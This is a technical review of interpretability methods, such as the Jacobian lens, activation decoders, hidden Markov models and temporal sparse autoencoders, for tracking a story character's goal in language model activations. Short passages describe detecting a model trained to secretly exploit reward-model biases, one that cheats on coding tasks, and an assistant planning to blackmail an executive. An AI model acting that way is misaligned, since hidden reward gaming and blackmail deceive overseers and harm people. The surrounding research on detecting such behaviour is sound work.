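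In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) used averaged activations to identify the genre of a chunk of text, usually a paragraph. They had Mistral-7B write texts from 669 prompts. GPT-4 Turbo then divided the texts into chunks and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people removed the mislabelled ones. For each chunk, the researchers averaged Mistral-7B's activations at one layer, and they trained several standard classifiers on 80% of the data.

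They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every genre equally. The best score was 0.98 on the remaining chunks and 0.71 on an existing collection of web texts with eight overlapping categories, such as opinion, persuasion and discussion. Scores rose with depth in the network.

The same classifiers did worse on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights, so training made genre easier for them to detect. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues treat this as evidence that their probes don't rely on spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because a trained model also represents individual words better than a random one, and a probe could recognise code or instructions by their typical words. The task was also easier than it would be with stories, because GPT-4 had already cut the texts into chunks where the genre changed. To average over a stretch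 of a story with a single goal, a researcher would first have to know where the goal changes.

### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that describes each activation in words from the model's own vocabulary, so it needs no labels. The method estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later in the text.

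The researchers calculate how a small change to the activation at position $t$ in layer $\ell$ would change the last layer's activation at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial x_{t'}^{(L)}}{\partial x_t^{(\ell)}}\right].$$

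To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own final step, in which a matrix $W_U$ gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

$$\operatorname{lens}(x) = \operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U \operatorname{norm}(J_\ell\, x)\big).$$

Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that a word can rank high in the lens's output without being the next word the model writes. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens gives "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

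The averaging limits what the lens can find. If a direction makes a word likelier in some contexts and less likely in others, the effects cancel. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes this by breaking the average Jacobian into independent channels. Channel $i$ has an input direction $v_i$, an output direction $u_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$. If $w_q$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $q$, the lens direction for that token is

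$$j_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\, \langle u_i, w_q \rangle\, v_i,$$

so channels with consistent effects across contexts count most. This should favour topics over goals. A text about ferries makes words about boats likelier almost everywhere, while Mara's goal makes "keys" likelier in the kitchen and "timetable" at the harbour.

### How long the top concept lasts

Gurnee and colleagues also measured how long concepts persist. They took the top-ranked word $c_t$ at each position and counted how often the same word was on top $\Delta$ tokens later. They then compared this rate with the rate after shuffling the positions:

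$$A_\ell(\Delta) = \log \frac{P(c_t = c_{t+\Delta})}{P_{\text{shuffled}}(c_t = c_{t+\Delta})}.$$

Suppose "ferry" is the top concept at 20 consecutive tokens of a 100-token passage, and each of the other 80 tokens has a top concept of its own. Then 19 of the 99 neighbouring pairs match. If the tokens were shuffled, an average of 3.8 pairs would match. Matches are five times as common as expected by chance, so $A(1) = \log 5 \approx 1.6$.

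In Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered from 0 to 100 by depth, $A$ stayed near zero in the early layers, rose sharply around layer 38, was highest through the middle of the network, and fell back towards zero after about layer 92. $A$ shows where concepts persist more than chance predicts, but it can't be used to work out how long they typically last, because a high value at short lags could come from concepts that last for a phrase or for several sentences.

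It can also miss the most persistent concepts. If "ferry" ranked first at every token of a passage, shuffling within that passage would change nothing, so $A$ would be zero. Subtracting a sequence's average activation, as Cagnetta and Acevedo did, has the same drawback.

The lens's readouts last longest in the middle layers, which contain more abstract concepts that can remain relevant while the words change. In the first third of the network, the readouts are noisy and show little coherent content. In the last few layers, the top word is usually the next token the model will write, which changes at nearly every position.

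The apparent lack of persistence in early layers could also come from the lens, because a single average matrix has to approximate the effect of many more layers there. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change around layer 38 without using the lens. They gave the model a blend of the input vectors for two country names and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. This supports a real boundary at that depth, though it doesn't test persistence.

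The lens's design may also favour lasting concepts, since it averages effects on later tokens as well as the current one. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold for a version that counts only the current token, but their detailed comparisons of lens versions measured how well each one found hidden concepts, not how long the concepts lasted.

Attention seems to carry many of these concepts forward. The researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copy lens directions most strongly and faithfully. At the most affected layers, only 67% of the top 25 words at each position stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's preferred next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. Much of what these heads copy is therefore not needed to predict the next word, as one would expect of a variable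 encoded continuously.

Word lists show more clearly when concepts disappear. The model read lists of 80 words, and the researchers checked at each comma which words were in the top 25 at any middle layer. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present, mostly recent ones. In lists made of four blocks, each from a single category, the words of a category appeared at the start of its block, stayed throughout it, and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting.

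We would expect a goal to produce this constant-then-jump pattern. But each new animal in the list is further evidence for the category, so this test is easier than the radio sentence, where the model would have to keep Mara's goal active without further evidence of it.

### Concepts held during unrelated text

Gurnee and colleagues tested a case closer to the radio sentence by asking models to think about one thing while writing another. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the lens's top word over a range of layers was "orange". When they told the model to work out $3^2 - 2$ instead, the lens gave "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In both cases, the lens switched to "edly", the next token, in the last layers. Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never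 appeared.

These results show that a concept can be active at a token where it doesn't help predict the text, but not that it is active at every token. In the larger tests with categories and arithmetic, a trial counted as a success if the target was the top word at even one layer and position.

A further experiment suggests that such concepts come and go from token to token. When the model had to think about both citrus fruits and farm animals, both were present at "ook" and neither at "on". When it had to think about citrus fruits and solve the sum, the fruits appeared at "ook" and the answer at "on". Where one of these two tasks was in the top ten, the other was too only 9% of the time, compared with 29% when the researchers measured them on separate prompts. A probe tested on a single word might therefore miss a concept that returns a token or two later.

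The instruction to concentrate may also matter less than it seems, because for categories and sums, the target appeared in the readout almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it. If "ferry" appeared in the readout during the radio sentence, the cause might be the earlier mention of a ferry rather than Mara's wish to catch it.

The closest lens evidence about a lasting goal comes from a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this aim. At the start of the model's replies, the lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even for prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". These words never appeared for a comparison model without the hidden aim. This goal persists across prompts, but it is the model's own rather than a character's, and the researchers read it at only one point in each reply. In another model, which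 had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were strongest when the researchers made the reply begin with "I", and weaker on average over the first 20 tokens of replies the model wrote without that prompt.

### What the lens can miss

A variable can guide a model's predictions without appearing in the lens readout. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of equal width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked it how many characters a line had, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the same kind of passage. For a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whatever the task, but replacing it with "French" changed only the model's answers about the language, and the model kept writing in Spanish.

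A character's goal may or may not affect predictions through the lens directions. If the model predicts what Mara does next as automatically as it continues a Spanish text, her goal might never appear in the lens, or might appear without affecting the prediction. But some longer-lasting variables do affect ordinary predictions through these directions. When the researchers removed the ten strongest directions at each token, the text stayed fluent, but predictions that depended on things like the topic of a clinical paper became more generic.

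The lens also doesn't show binding, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, so its words don't reveal which sibling wants to leave. They also describe work by Paul Bogdan and Jack Lindsey, who found that models represent a person's traits in one format while the text is about that person and in another afterwards. Only the first format was available for answering questions about those traits. If models represent goals the same way, the lens might stop showing Mara's goal whenever the text turns to Tom, even though the model still represents it.

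Goals that take several words are also a problem, because each lens direction corresponds to a single token. The researchers had Claude write passages that would naturally continue with a given word, then averaged the activations at the end of those passages. With the resulting directions, they could identify "blackmail", which the lens showed only as "black". But someone must choose the words in advance, which is impractical for every possible goal.

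In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note that the brain keeps a thought active through recurrent loops, which a transformer largely lacks. A transformer can instead use attention to retrieve earlier information, so Gurnee and colleagues think the concepts in a model may change more abruptly from token to token than human thoughts do over time.

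Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on trace conditioning, in which an animal has to link two stimuli separated by a gap. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the lens paper, then suggested a version for Claude in which the first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words between them. In preliminary results, removing the lens concepts hurt the model's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. The model may have used the lens directions to hold the first word throughout the gap, or only to recall it at the end. Removing the concepts only at the unrelated words would help separate these explanations.

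Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, contributed a commentary to the same collection. He reproduced the core claims on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds them convincing. He is less sure of the detailed claims about how these representations are structured, including the persistence result, and thinks some may have other explanations or may not hold for other models. *J-Space* (2026) reproduced a version of the spider example on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, before a simpler lens without the Jacobian could find it. That test used one prompt and one position, so it doesn't show how long a concept lasts.

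### Decoders that answer in plain language

In 2024 Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, in which a second language model, the decoder, learns to answer questions about the first model's activations. The decoder answers in sentences, which can express relations that a list of words can't, such as that Tom wants Mara to stay. For training, they gave the first model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by an ordinary conversation. The decoder received activations from the conversation but not from the instruction, and learned to answer questions such as how the assistant would speak.

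Leaving out the instruction's activations prevents the decoder from learning to read the instruction's words, so it has to use whatever the later tokens picked up through attention. A researcher could apply the same idea to the ferry story by giving a decoder only the activations from "The radio plays an old song" and asking what Mara wants. A correct answer would require information from the earlier sentences.

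Activation oracles, introduced by Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues in 2025, use a broader mix of training tasks, including predicting the text around an activation. They could report some facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning but that weren't in the text it was reading. In a natural language autoencoder, which needs no questions, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Gurnee and colleagues warn that because the two models train together, they may come to rely on false descriptions that still help with rebuilding.

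To reduce that risk, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the rebuilding step in advance and trained only the model that proposes the phrases, a method they call the oracle lens. For activations from Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases accounted for an average of 31% of the variance, after adjusting for the variance of different directions. In a scenario in which an AI assistant finds compromising emails about an executive, the phrases at the end of one email included "blackmail him by revealing" and "personal leverage over him". A longer phrase described the blackmail as a way to make the executive change his behaviour.

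Such a phrase can link an action to its target and purpose. But the plan it describes seems to be the assistant's own, and the researchers did not test whether the method could distinguish several characters' goals. At most tokens, the phrases resembled upcoming text, but at full stops, line breaks and the ends of messages, they more often commented on the situation. This is consistent with models storing information at punctuation, so a goal might be easier to decode at the full stop after "song" than at "old".

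The greatest difficulty with text decoders is that they are language models and can make their own inferences. Razzhigaev and colleagues showed that a network can partly reconstruct the preceding text from a single token's activations. If a decoder can recover "wants her to stay, so he hides her keys" from an activation, it can infer Tom's goal from those words and answer correctly even if the model being studied never represented the goal. The risk is greatest for goals that are easy to infer from the text, which are also the ones for which researchers have reliable labels.

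Methods can disagree about when a model starts to represent something. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka late at night, and Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. According to the natural language autoencoder, the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message. An auditing agent with the Jacobian lens found nothing specifically Russian before the word "vodka". Its answers about this conversation scored 6.0 out of 10, while an agent with the autoencoder scored 9.9. But the scoring treated the autoencoder's earlier findings as correct, so the scores can't show when the model began to represent the user as Russian. Researchers would face the same problem if two decoders disagreed about when a model represents Mara as giving up on the ferry.

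### Models with discrete hidden states

None of the methods so far models change over time. A hidden Markov model does, and it suits variables that stay constant and then jump. It assumes that each activation depends on one of $K$ hidden states $z_t$, and that the state usually stays the same from one token to the next:

$$P(z_t = j \mid z_{t-1} = i) = A_{ij}, \qquad x_t \mid z_t = k \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

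A state lasts for $1/(1 - A_{kk})$ tokens on average, so $A_{kk} = 0.98$ gives 50 tokens. A switching linear dynamical system is more flexible. It also lets the activations change while the state stays the same, with a different rule for each state:

$$x_t = B_{z_t} x_{t-1} + c_{z_t} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Slow change within an event and a jump between events can then appear in the same model.

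In the earlier numerical example, the scores were 0.5 or −0.5 with noise of 1, so each token after Mara's change of plan adds 0.5 on average to the log odds of the new goal. If such a model assumes a 0.98 chance of staying in the same state, these additions must total $\log(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.9$ before a switch becomes the better explanation, which takes about eight typical tokens. One misleading token is therefore unlikely to cause a false change, but the six tokens after Mara's decision would often be too few for the model to detect the real one. If the scores were 1 and −1, about two tokens would be enough.

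This steadiness can mislead a researcher who wants to know what the language model represents. Even if the activations contain no trace of Mara's goal during the radio sentence, a hidden Markov model will still assign the ferry state there, because it carries the state forward itself. The decoder for stories about people and rooms had the same problem, because it filled in unchanged facts on its own. Hidden Markov models also normally use the whole sequence, including later tokens the language model had not yet processed. To find out what information was available at "song", a researcher has to run the estimate forwards only and check whether the activations at that sentence add any evidence.

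A single hidden state is also a poor fit for a story with several variables. Three topics and five possible goals for each of two characters give 75 combinations, most of which would rarely occur in the data. Separate chains for the topic and for each character's goal would need only 13 states in total. The researcher would still need labels to establish that a fitted chain follows Tom's goal and not, for example, whose turn it is to speak.

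Researchers have applied these models to reasoning more than to stories. In 2025, Jack David Carson and Amir Reisizadeh fitted a switching linear dynamical system to language models' activations during step-by-step reasoning, with one time step per sentence. They reduced the activations to 40 dimensions, which kept about half of the variance, and found four states that they interpreted as phases of reasoning. A model with one time step per sentence could follow Mara's goal through most of the ferry story but could not locate a change within the last sentence.

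Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, also treated activations as a time series, but without fitting hidden states. They recorded 128 of GPT-2-medium's activation values while it generated 256 tokens, then computed a score that combined long-range correlation with how much the synchrony between those values varied over time. The score was higher for reasoning prompts than for prompts that asked the model to repeat a word. It was also higher for reasoning prompts than when the researchers made the model's word choice very random or damaged its last layers.

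Much of the contrast with repetition could come from the text itself, since a repeated word gives the language model almost nothing new to represent. The score also summarises a whole passage, so it doesn't show a variable's value or the token at which that value changes. To test a switching-state model on goals, researchers would need stories in which each character's goal is known at every token and changes at varied points in the sentence. They could then compare the switching-state model's change points with the true ones and with those from a per-token probe.

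## What standard sparse autoencoders assume about time, and splitting the predictable from the new

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it could reveal a goal that nobody had thought to look for. But a standard SAE encodes each token separately. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana and colleagues argue that SAE training therefore treats the features at different tokens as independent, and that this conflicts with how language models represent text. They propose Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new.

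Lubana and colleagues call their method "Temporal SAE" in the ICLR 2026 version of *Priors in Time*. Bhalla and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which trains some features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens. The preprint of *Priors in Time* reports the same figures as the conference version for reconstruction and for similarity to slow and fast signals.

### SAE training as Bayesian estimation

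Let $f_t$ be the list of feature strengths at token $t$, and let $W$ be the dictionary, with one feature direction per column. Over a text of $T$ tokens, SAE training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \|x_t - W f_t\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(f_t),$$

where the penalty $R$ grows with the number or strength of the active features and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

This sum also has a Bayesian interpretation. The most probable strengths, given the activations, are those that minimise $-\log P(x \mid f) - \log P(f)$. If each activation is $W f_t$ plus Gaussian noise, the first term is the squared error, apart from constants. The penalty plays the role of the second term, so training implicitly uses the prior

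$$P(f_1, \dots, f_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(f_t)}.$$

Because this is a product with one factor per token, the features at one token carry no information about the features at the next. All the factors have the same form, so the expected number of active features is the same at token 5 and token 500.

Some SAEs cap the number of active features instead of using a penalty. A TopK SAE uses exactly $K$ features at every token. A BatchTopK SAE fixes only the average over a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others. Lubana and colleagues show that the prior has the same product form in both cases.

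The independence assumption fits ordinary text badly. Suppose a travel feature is active at 2% of the tokens in a large corpus. Under the prior, the probability that it is active at ten particular tokens in a row is $0.02^{10}$, or about $10^{-17}$, but a run of that length would be unremarkable in the ferry story.

### Measuring dependence and dimension

Lubana and colleagues tested both assumptions by measuring activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Activations resembled those from 5 to 20 tokens earlier, and how closely they resembled them changed with position in the text.

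The researchers found that 500 preceding activations account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one. This figure is an upper limit on how well a linear combination of the earlier activations could predict the current one, because the researchers chose the best combination after seeing it. Even 500 random directions would account for about 22% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. But 80% is far higher, so the activations are clearly not independent.

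For the second assumption, the researchers estimated how many directions the activations occupy at each position. They scaled each activation to length one and compared activations at the same position in many different texts. If $s_{t,i}$ is the share of squared length along the $i$-th main direction at position $t$, the effective dimension is

$$d_t = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_{t,i}^2}.$$

The effective dimension $d_t$ equals $k$ when the activations are spread evenly over $k$ directions. It rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that the number of concepts needed to explain an activation grows as the context gets longer.

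This conclusion doesn't follow from the measurement, because $d_t$ describes variety across texts. Suppose ten texts have ten different topics, and each activation contains only its own text's topic. Each activation needs only one feature, yet $d_t$ is 10. Texts often begin in similar ways and then diverge, which could raise $d_t$ even if later tokens need no more features than earlier ones.

Lubana and colleagues report more direct evidence in an earlier version of the paper, where SAE reconstructions get worse over the course of a text. This would happen if later activations needed more features than the SAE allows, but other changes in the activations could also make them harder to reconstruct.

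### How a small budget makes features switch

The preprint also contains a mathematical result about SAEs that allow too few active features. Suppose the activations near some point can vary in $m$ independent ways, and the SAE can use only $K$ features at once, with $K < m$. Any fixed set of $K$ features covers at most $K$ dimensions, so it can't reproduce all the variation. If the reconstruction error is still small, the set of active features must change somewhere nearby, so two very similar activations will have different active features.

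A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose the activations can have any length and any angle, so $m = 2$, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. Its dictionary has a direction at every multiple of 10 degrees. As the tone of a letter slowly grows warmer, the activation turns from 14 to 16 degrees while its length stays at 1.

| | Activation at 14° | Activation at 16° |
|---|---|---|
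| Active feature | 10° | 20° |
| Strength | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Share of squared length lost | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The two activations have a cosine similarity of 0.999, but their codes share no active features, so the codes' similarity is zero. A researcher looking only at the features would see an abrupt shift where the language model's activation barely changed.

With a budget of two active features, the SAE could represent both activations exactly using directions at 0 and 90 degrees. The same two features would stay active, and their strengths would change from 0.970 and 0.242 to 0.961 and 0.276. The larger budget makes this solution possible, but training may not find it.

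The result applies to any two similar activations, whether or not they come from neighbouring tokens. It also depends on how many ways the activations vary near a single point, which $d_t$ doesn't measure. The conference version leaves the result out of its main argument. Switching is still a plausible reason SAE features flicker, but the preprint's measurements don't show how much of the flickering it causes.

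### Reading context from a single activation

A trained SAE can produce codes that persist across tokens even with an independence prior. The encoder computes its features from $x_t$, and by the middle layers attention has brought information from earlier tokens into $x_t$. If the activations at "radio" and "song" both have a component along a travel direction, the SAE can activate its travel feature at both words without any information about their order, and the codes are correlated because the activations are.

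The penalty doesn't discourage persistence either. If $R$ is the sum of the strengths, a feature with strength 1 adds $\lambda$ to the loss at each token where it is active. Ten such tokens add $10\lambda$, whether they are consecutive or come from ten different documents. Shuffling all the tokens in the training data would leave the total loss unchanged.

Because a standard SAE ignores the order of tokens, it can miss a signal that is faint but lasting. For a single feature on its own, the best strength under this penalty is the size of the signal minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the SAE drops every signal weaker than 0.4. A signal of 0.3 that lasts for 50 tokens contributes $50 \times 0.3^2 = 4.5$ to the total squared length, while a signal of 2 at a single token contributes only $2^2 = 4$. The SAE still keeps the single-token signal and drops the lasting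 one, because it encodes each token separately and the lasting signal is below 0.4 at all 50 tokens. If a model encodes Mara's goal faintly throughout the radio sentence, a standard SAE could miss it for this reason.

Order also doesn't affect which dictionary the SAE learns. One feature that stays active throughout a travel story might work as well as two, one active at the nouns and the other at the remaining words. If both dictionaries give the same loss, training doesn't favor the one with the steady feature.

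### The persistence of ordinary SAE directions

Luo and colleagues investigated whether features in standard SAEs persist across tokens. They trained two kinds of SAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A Matryoshka SAE nests a small dictionary inside a larger one. They trained both kinds on individual tokens in shuffled order, so training could not reward features for persisting.

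Let $d_j$ be the direction of feature $j$, scaled to length one, and let $p_j(t) = d_j \cdot x_t$ be the activation's component along it. The persistence of the feature after $\tau$ tokens is

$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t+\tau) \mid j \text{ active at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t)\,]}{\mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t) \mid j \text{ active at } t\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p_j(t)\,]}.$$

Suppose the component averages 0.2 over all tokens and 1.2 where the feature is active. If it averages 0.5 16 tokens after the feature was active, then $R_j(16) = (0.5 - 0.2)/(1.2 - 0.2) = 0.3$. A value of 1 means the whole increase remains, and 0 means the component has returned to its usual level.

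The researchers measured $R_j$ at distances of up to 512 tokens, in natural documents and in a control made by joining sentences from different documents so that no two neighbouring sentences had the same source. Each sentence in the control still made sense, but the text had no continuing topic or story.

Persistence fell much more slowly with distance in the natural documents, roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$, compared with $\tau^{-0.87}$ to $\tau^{-0.92}$ in the control. At these rates, persistence at 64 tokens is 26% of its one-token value in natural documents, but only 2–3% in the control. In natural documents, it was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens. Directions from SAEs that ignore time can therefore correspond to signals that last well beyond a sentence.

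However, $R_j$ measures the activation's component along the feature's direction, and this component can remain above its usual level after it has become too weak for the SAE to select the feature. This helps reconcile the result with Cagnetta and Acevedo's finding that the most active SAE features stay on for less than two tokens on average.

The measure also doesn't distinguish a continuous signal from one that keeps coming back. $R_j(16) = 0.3$ could mean that 30% of the increase remains every time, or that the full increase is present in 30% of cases and absent in the rest. The second would happen if the feature responded to the word "ferry" and a story kept repeating that word. The shuffled control breaks up such repetition along with everything else that holds a document together.

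In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tested whether past features contain information that the SAE misses at the current token. They added earlier strengths to the ordinary reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$:

$$\hat{x}_t^{\,\text{ctx}} = \hat{x}_t + W\,(w_\tau \odot f_{t-\tau}).$$

Here $w_\tau$ contains one learned weight per feature, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 documents and measured the reduction in squared error on 100 others.

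| Model and SAE | One token back | Furthest distance reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (32 tokens) |
| Pythia-160M, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (32 tokens) |
| Gemma-2-2B, both SAEs | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (16 tokens) |

*Share of the SAE's reconstruction error removed by adding past features.*

Features from unrelated text gave no improvement, so the gain depends on the real context. Between 76% and 91% of the weights at a distance of one token were positive, so most features helped by adding back some of their own direction. We would expect this if standard SAEs drop lasting signals when they become faint.

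But the gains are small. The BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B explained about 73% of the variance, so removing 0.40% of the remaining error adds only about 0.1 percentage points. The correction is deliberately simple. It uses one earlier position at a time and a fixed weight for each feature. In a later test, the researchers also let each past feature add the directions of eight others. Features with similar directions helped more than features that tend to be active nearby in the text, so the useful information still lay mainly along or close to the feature's own direction.

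The original criticism is therefore partly right. SAE training ignores the order of tokens, so it can drop faint lasting signals and doesn't favor steady features. But the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that standard SAEs can't represent information from context, and ignoring order seems to worsen reconstruction only slightly. The bigger problem may be interpretation, because the features don't show which parts of an activation come from the context and which are new at the current token.

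### How Temporal Feature Analysis works

TFA makes that separation explicit. For each token, it carries out the following steps:

1. It converts the current activation and all the earlier ones into rough lists of feature strengths, using the dictionary and setting negative values to zero.
2. An attention layer, separate from those of the language model, compares the current list with the earlier lists and returns a weighted mix of the earlier ones. This mix is the predictable code, $f_t^{\text{pred}}$.
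3. TFA decodes the predictable code and subtracts the result from the current activation.
4. A TopK or BatchTopK encoder turns the remainder into a sparse code, $f_t^{\text{new}}$, for what the current token adds.

The two codes share one dictionary, and training minimises

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big\|x_t - W\,(f_t^{\text{pred}} + f_t^{\text{new}})\big\|^2 + \lambda\, R(f_t^{\text{new}}).$$

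The penalty, or the cap that replaces it, applies only to the new code, so the predictable code can use any number of features.

For an idealised example, suppose that activations have two numbers, one for travel and one for bad news. In the last sentence of the ferry story, they might be as follows:

| Token | Activation | Predictable part | New part |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is" | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
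| "cancelled" | (3, 2) | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| "and" | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (0, 0) |

At "cancelled", attention can copy the travel component from earlier tokens, but not the bad-news component, because those tokens don't contain it. At "and", attention can copy both components from "cancelled". A standard SAE with one feature for each component, and only one active feature allowed per token, would keep only the travel component at "cancelled".

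The predictable part is whatever TFA can rebuild from earlier tokens, using the current activation to determine which of them the attention layer draws on. At "She", for instance, the layer could select tokens about Mara because the activation at "She" already resembles theirs. The name "predictable" is therefore slightly misleading, since TFA doesn't forecast the activation before the token arrives.

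TFA also assumes that the new codes at different tokens are independent, although surprises in a text often come in clusters. After "cancelled", for example, the next few words may all contain news about Mara's plans. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold and suggest relaxing it in future versions.

### Slow signals and reconstruction

For their main experiments, the researchers trained TFA and three standard SAEs on a billion activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. TFA reconstructed new activations about as well as the best SAE. It explained 73% of the variance on simple stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, compared with 72%, 79% and 75% for a BatchTopK SAE.

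They then tested whether the predictable code captures the slowly changing part of the activations. They treated the activations in each story of up to 100 tokens as a signal over time and split it into slow and fast parts at cycles of about 20 tokens, with roughly half of the signal in each part. They compared each part with a code using centred kernel alignment, which is high when the same pairs of tokens are similar in both, even if the two use different dimensions.

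| | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | BatchTopK SAE | TFA, new code | TFA, predictable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow part | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Fast part | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.18 |

*Similarity between each code and the slow and fast parts of the activations.*

TFA separates the slow and fast parts much more clearly than the SAEs do. The SAEs resemble the fast part more, but their similarity to the slow part is far from zero, as expected if they extract some context from each activation.

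Some of TFA's advantage follows from its design. A weighted average of many earlier tokens usually changes slowly, whatever information it contains. The comparison doesn't include a simple running average of the activations, which might also score well on the slow part.

### Event boundaries in stories

Variables such as Mara's goal tend to stay constant and then jump, so a useful code should do more than change slowly. The first evidence comes from TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. Lubana and colleagues plotted each code's path through a story in three dimensions and measured how winding it was. For one story about a baby choosing a present, the score was 2.8 for the predictable code, 77 for the original activations and between 87 and 1,069 for the SAEs. Uses of "and" were close together in the SAE codes wherever they occurred, whereas in the predictable code each "and" was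 close to the other words from the same event.

For a larger test, the researchers had GPT-5 write 50 stories with sudden changes of event, most shorter than 150 tokens. GPT-5 also labelled the event boundaries, and the researchers checked that the labels matched their own intuitions. They subtracted each story's average code, then compared pairs of tokens from the same event with pairs from different events. The predictable code was much more similar within events than across them, while the new code and the SAE codes generally had low similarity between tokens.

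The design leaves open the possibility that the code drifts steadily through the story regardless of its events. Such a code would also be more similar within events, because tokens from the same event are closer together in the text. In a story with three events of 30 tokens each, two tokens from the same event are about 10 tokens apart on average, and two from different events are about 40 apart. To rule out drift, the researchers would need to compare same-event and different-event pairs separated by the same number of tokens.

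The similarity maps show blocks with fairly sharp edges, which is some evidence against pure drift. When the researchers added noise to the activations, small blocks merged into larger ones, which suggests that the predictable code reflects events at more than one scale.

When the event changes, the kind of text may change too. In the example story the researchers published, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens a laptop, and the text continues as a Python program. The researchers gave GPT-5 this story and two others as examples to follow. A representation that tracked only format would find the boundary between prose and Python without tracking the event. Changes such as Mara's decision to call her aunt, where the setting and style stay the same, would be a much harder test.

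### Misleading sentences, conversations and graphs

Garden-path sentences lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", "man" first looks like a noun but is actually the verb, meaning to operate. Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes over the subject, verb and object phrases and measured the similarity between these averages. The similarities were almost the same in both types of sentence for the predictable code, but varied considerably for the SAEs and the new code. Grouping the words by their predictable codes also put "man" with "the boat", as the correct reading requires.

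They interpret this as evidence that the predictable code captures the correct structure. But the language model processes "man" before "the boat", so the activation at "man" can't reflect the later words. At most, as the researchers note, it can keep both readings available. TFA also builds the predictable code at "the boat" partly from earlier tokens, including "man", which could make the two similar regardless of grammar. A code that was insensitive to individual words would also give similar results for both types of sentence.

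The experiment on conversations comes closer to studying a persistent variable that belongs to a person. The researchers ran a chat version of Gemma-2-2B on the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations between users and an AI assistant, although they had trained TFA on activations from the original version. In a two-dimensional map, only the predictable code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, and it also arranged them from early to late. Its path through a conversation was much smoother, with a winding score of about 2, compared with 25 to 30 for the other codes. The predictable code reflects whose turn it is, which stays constant for many tokens. The experiment didn't test whether the code also reflects what either party wants.

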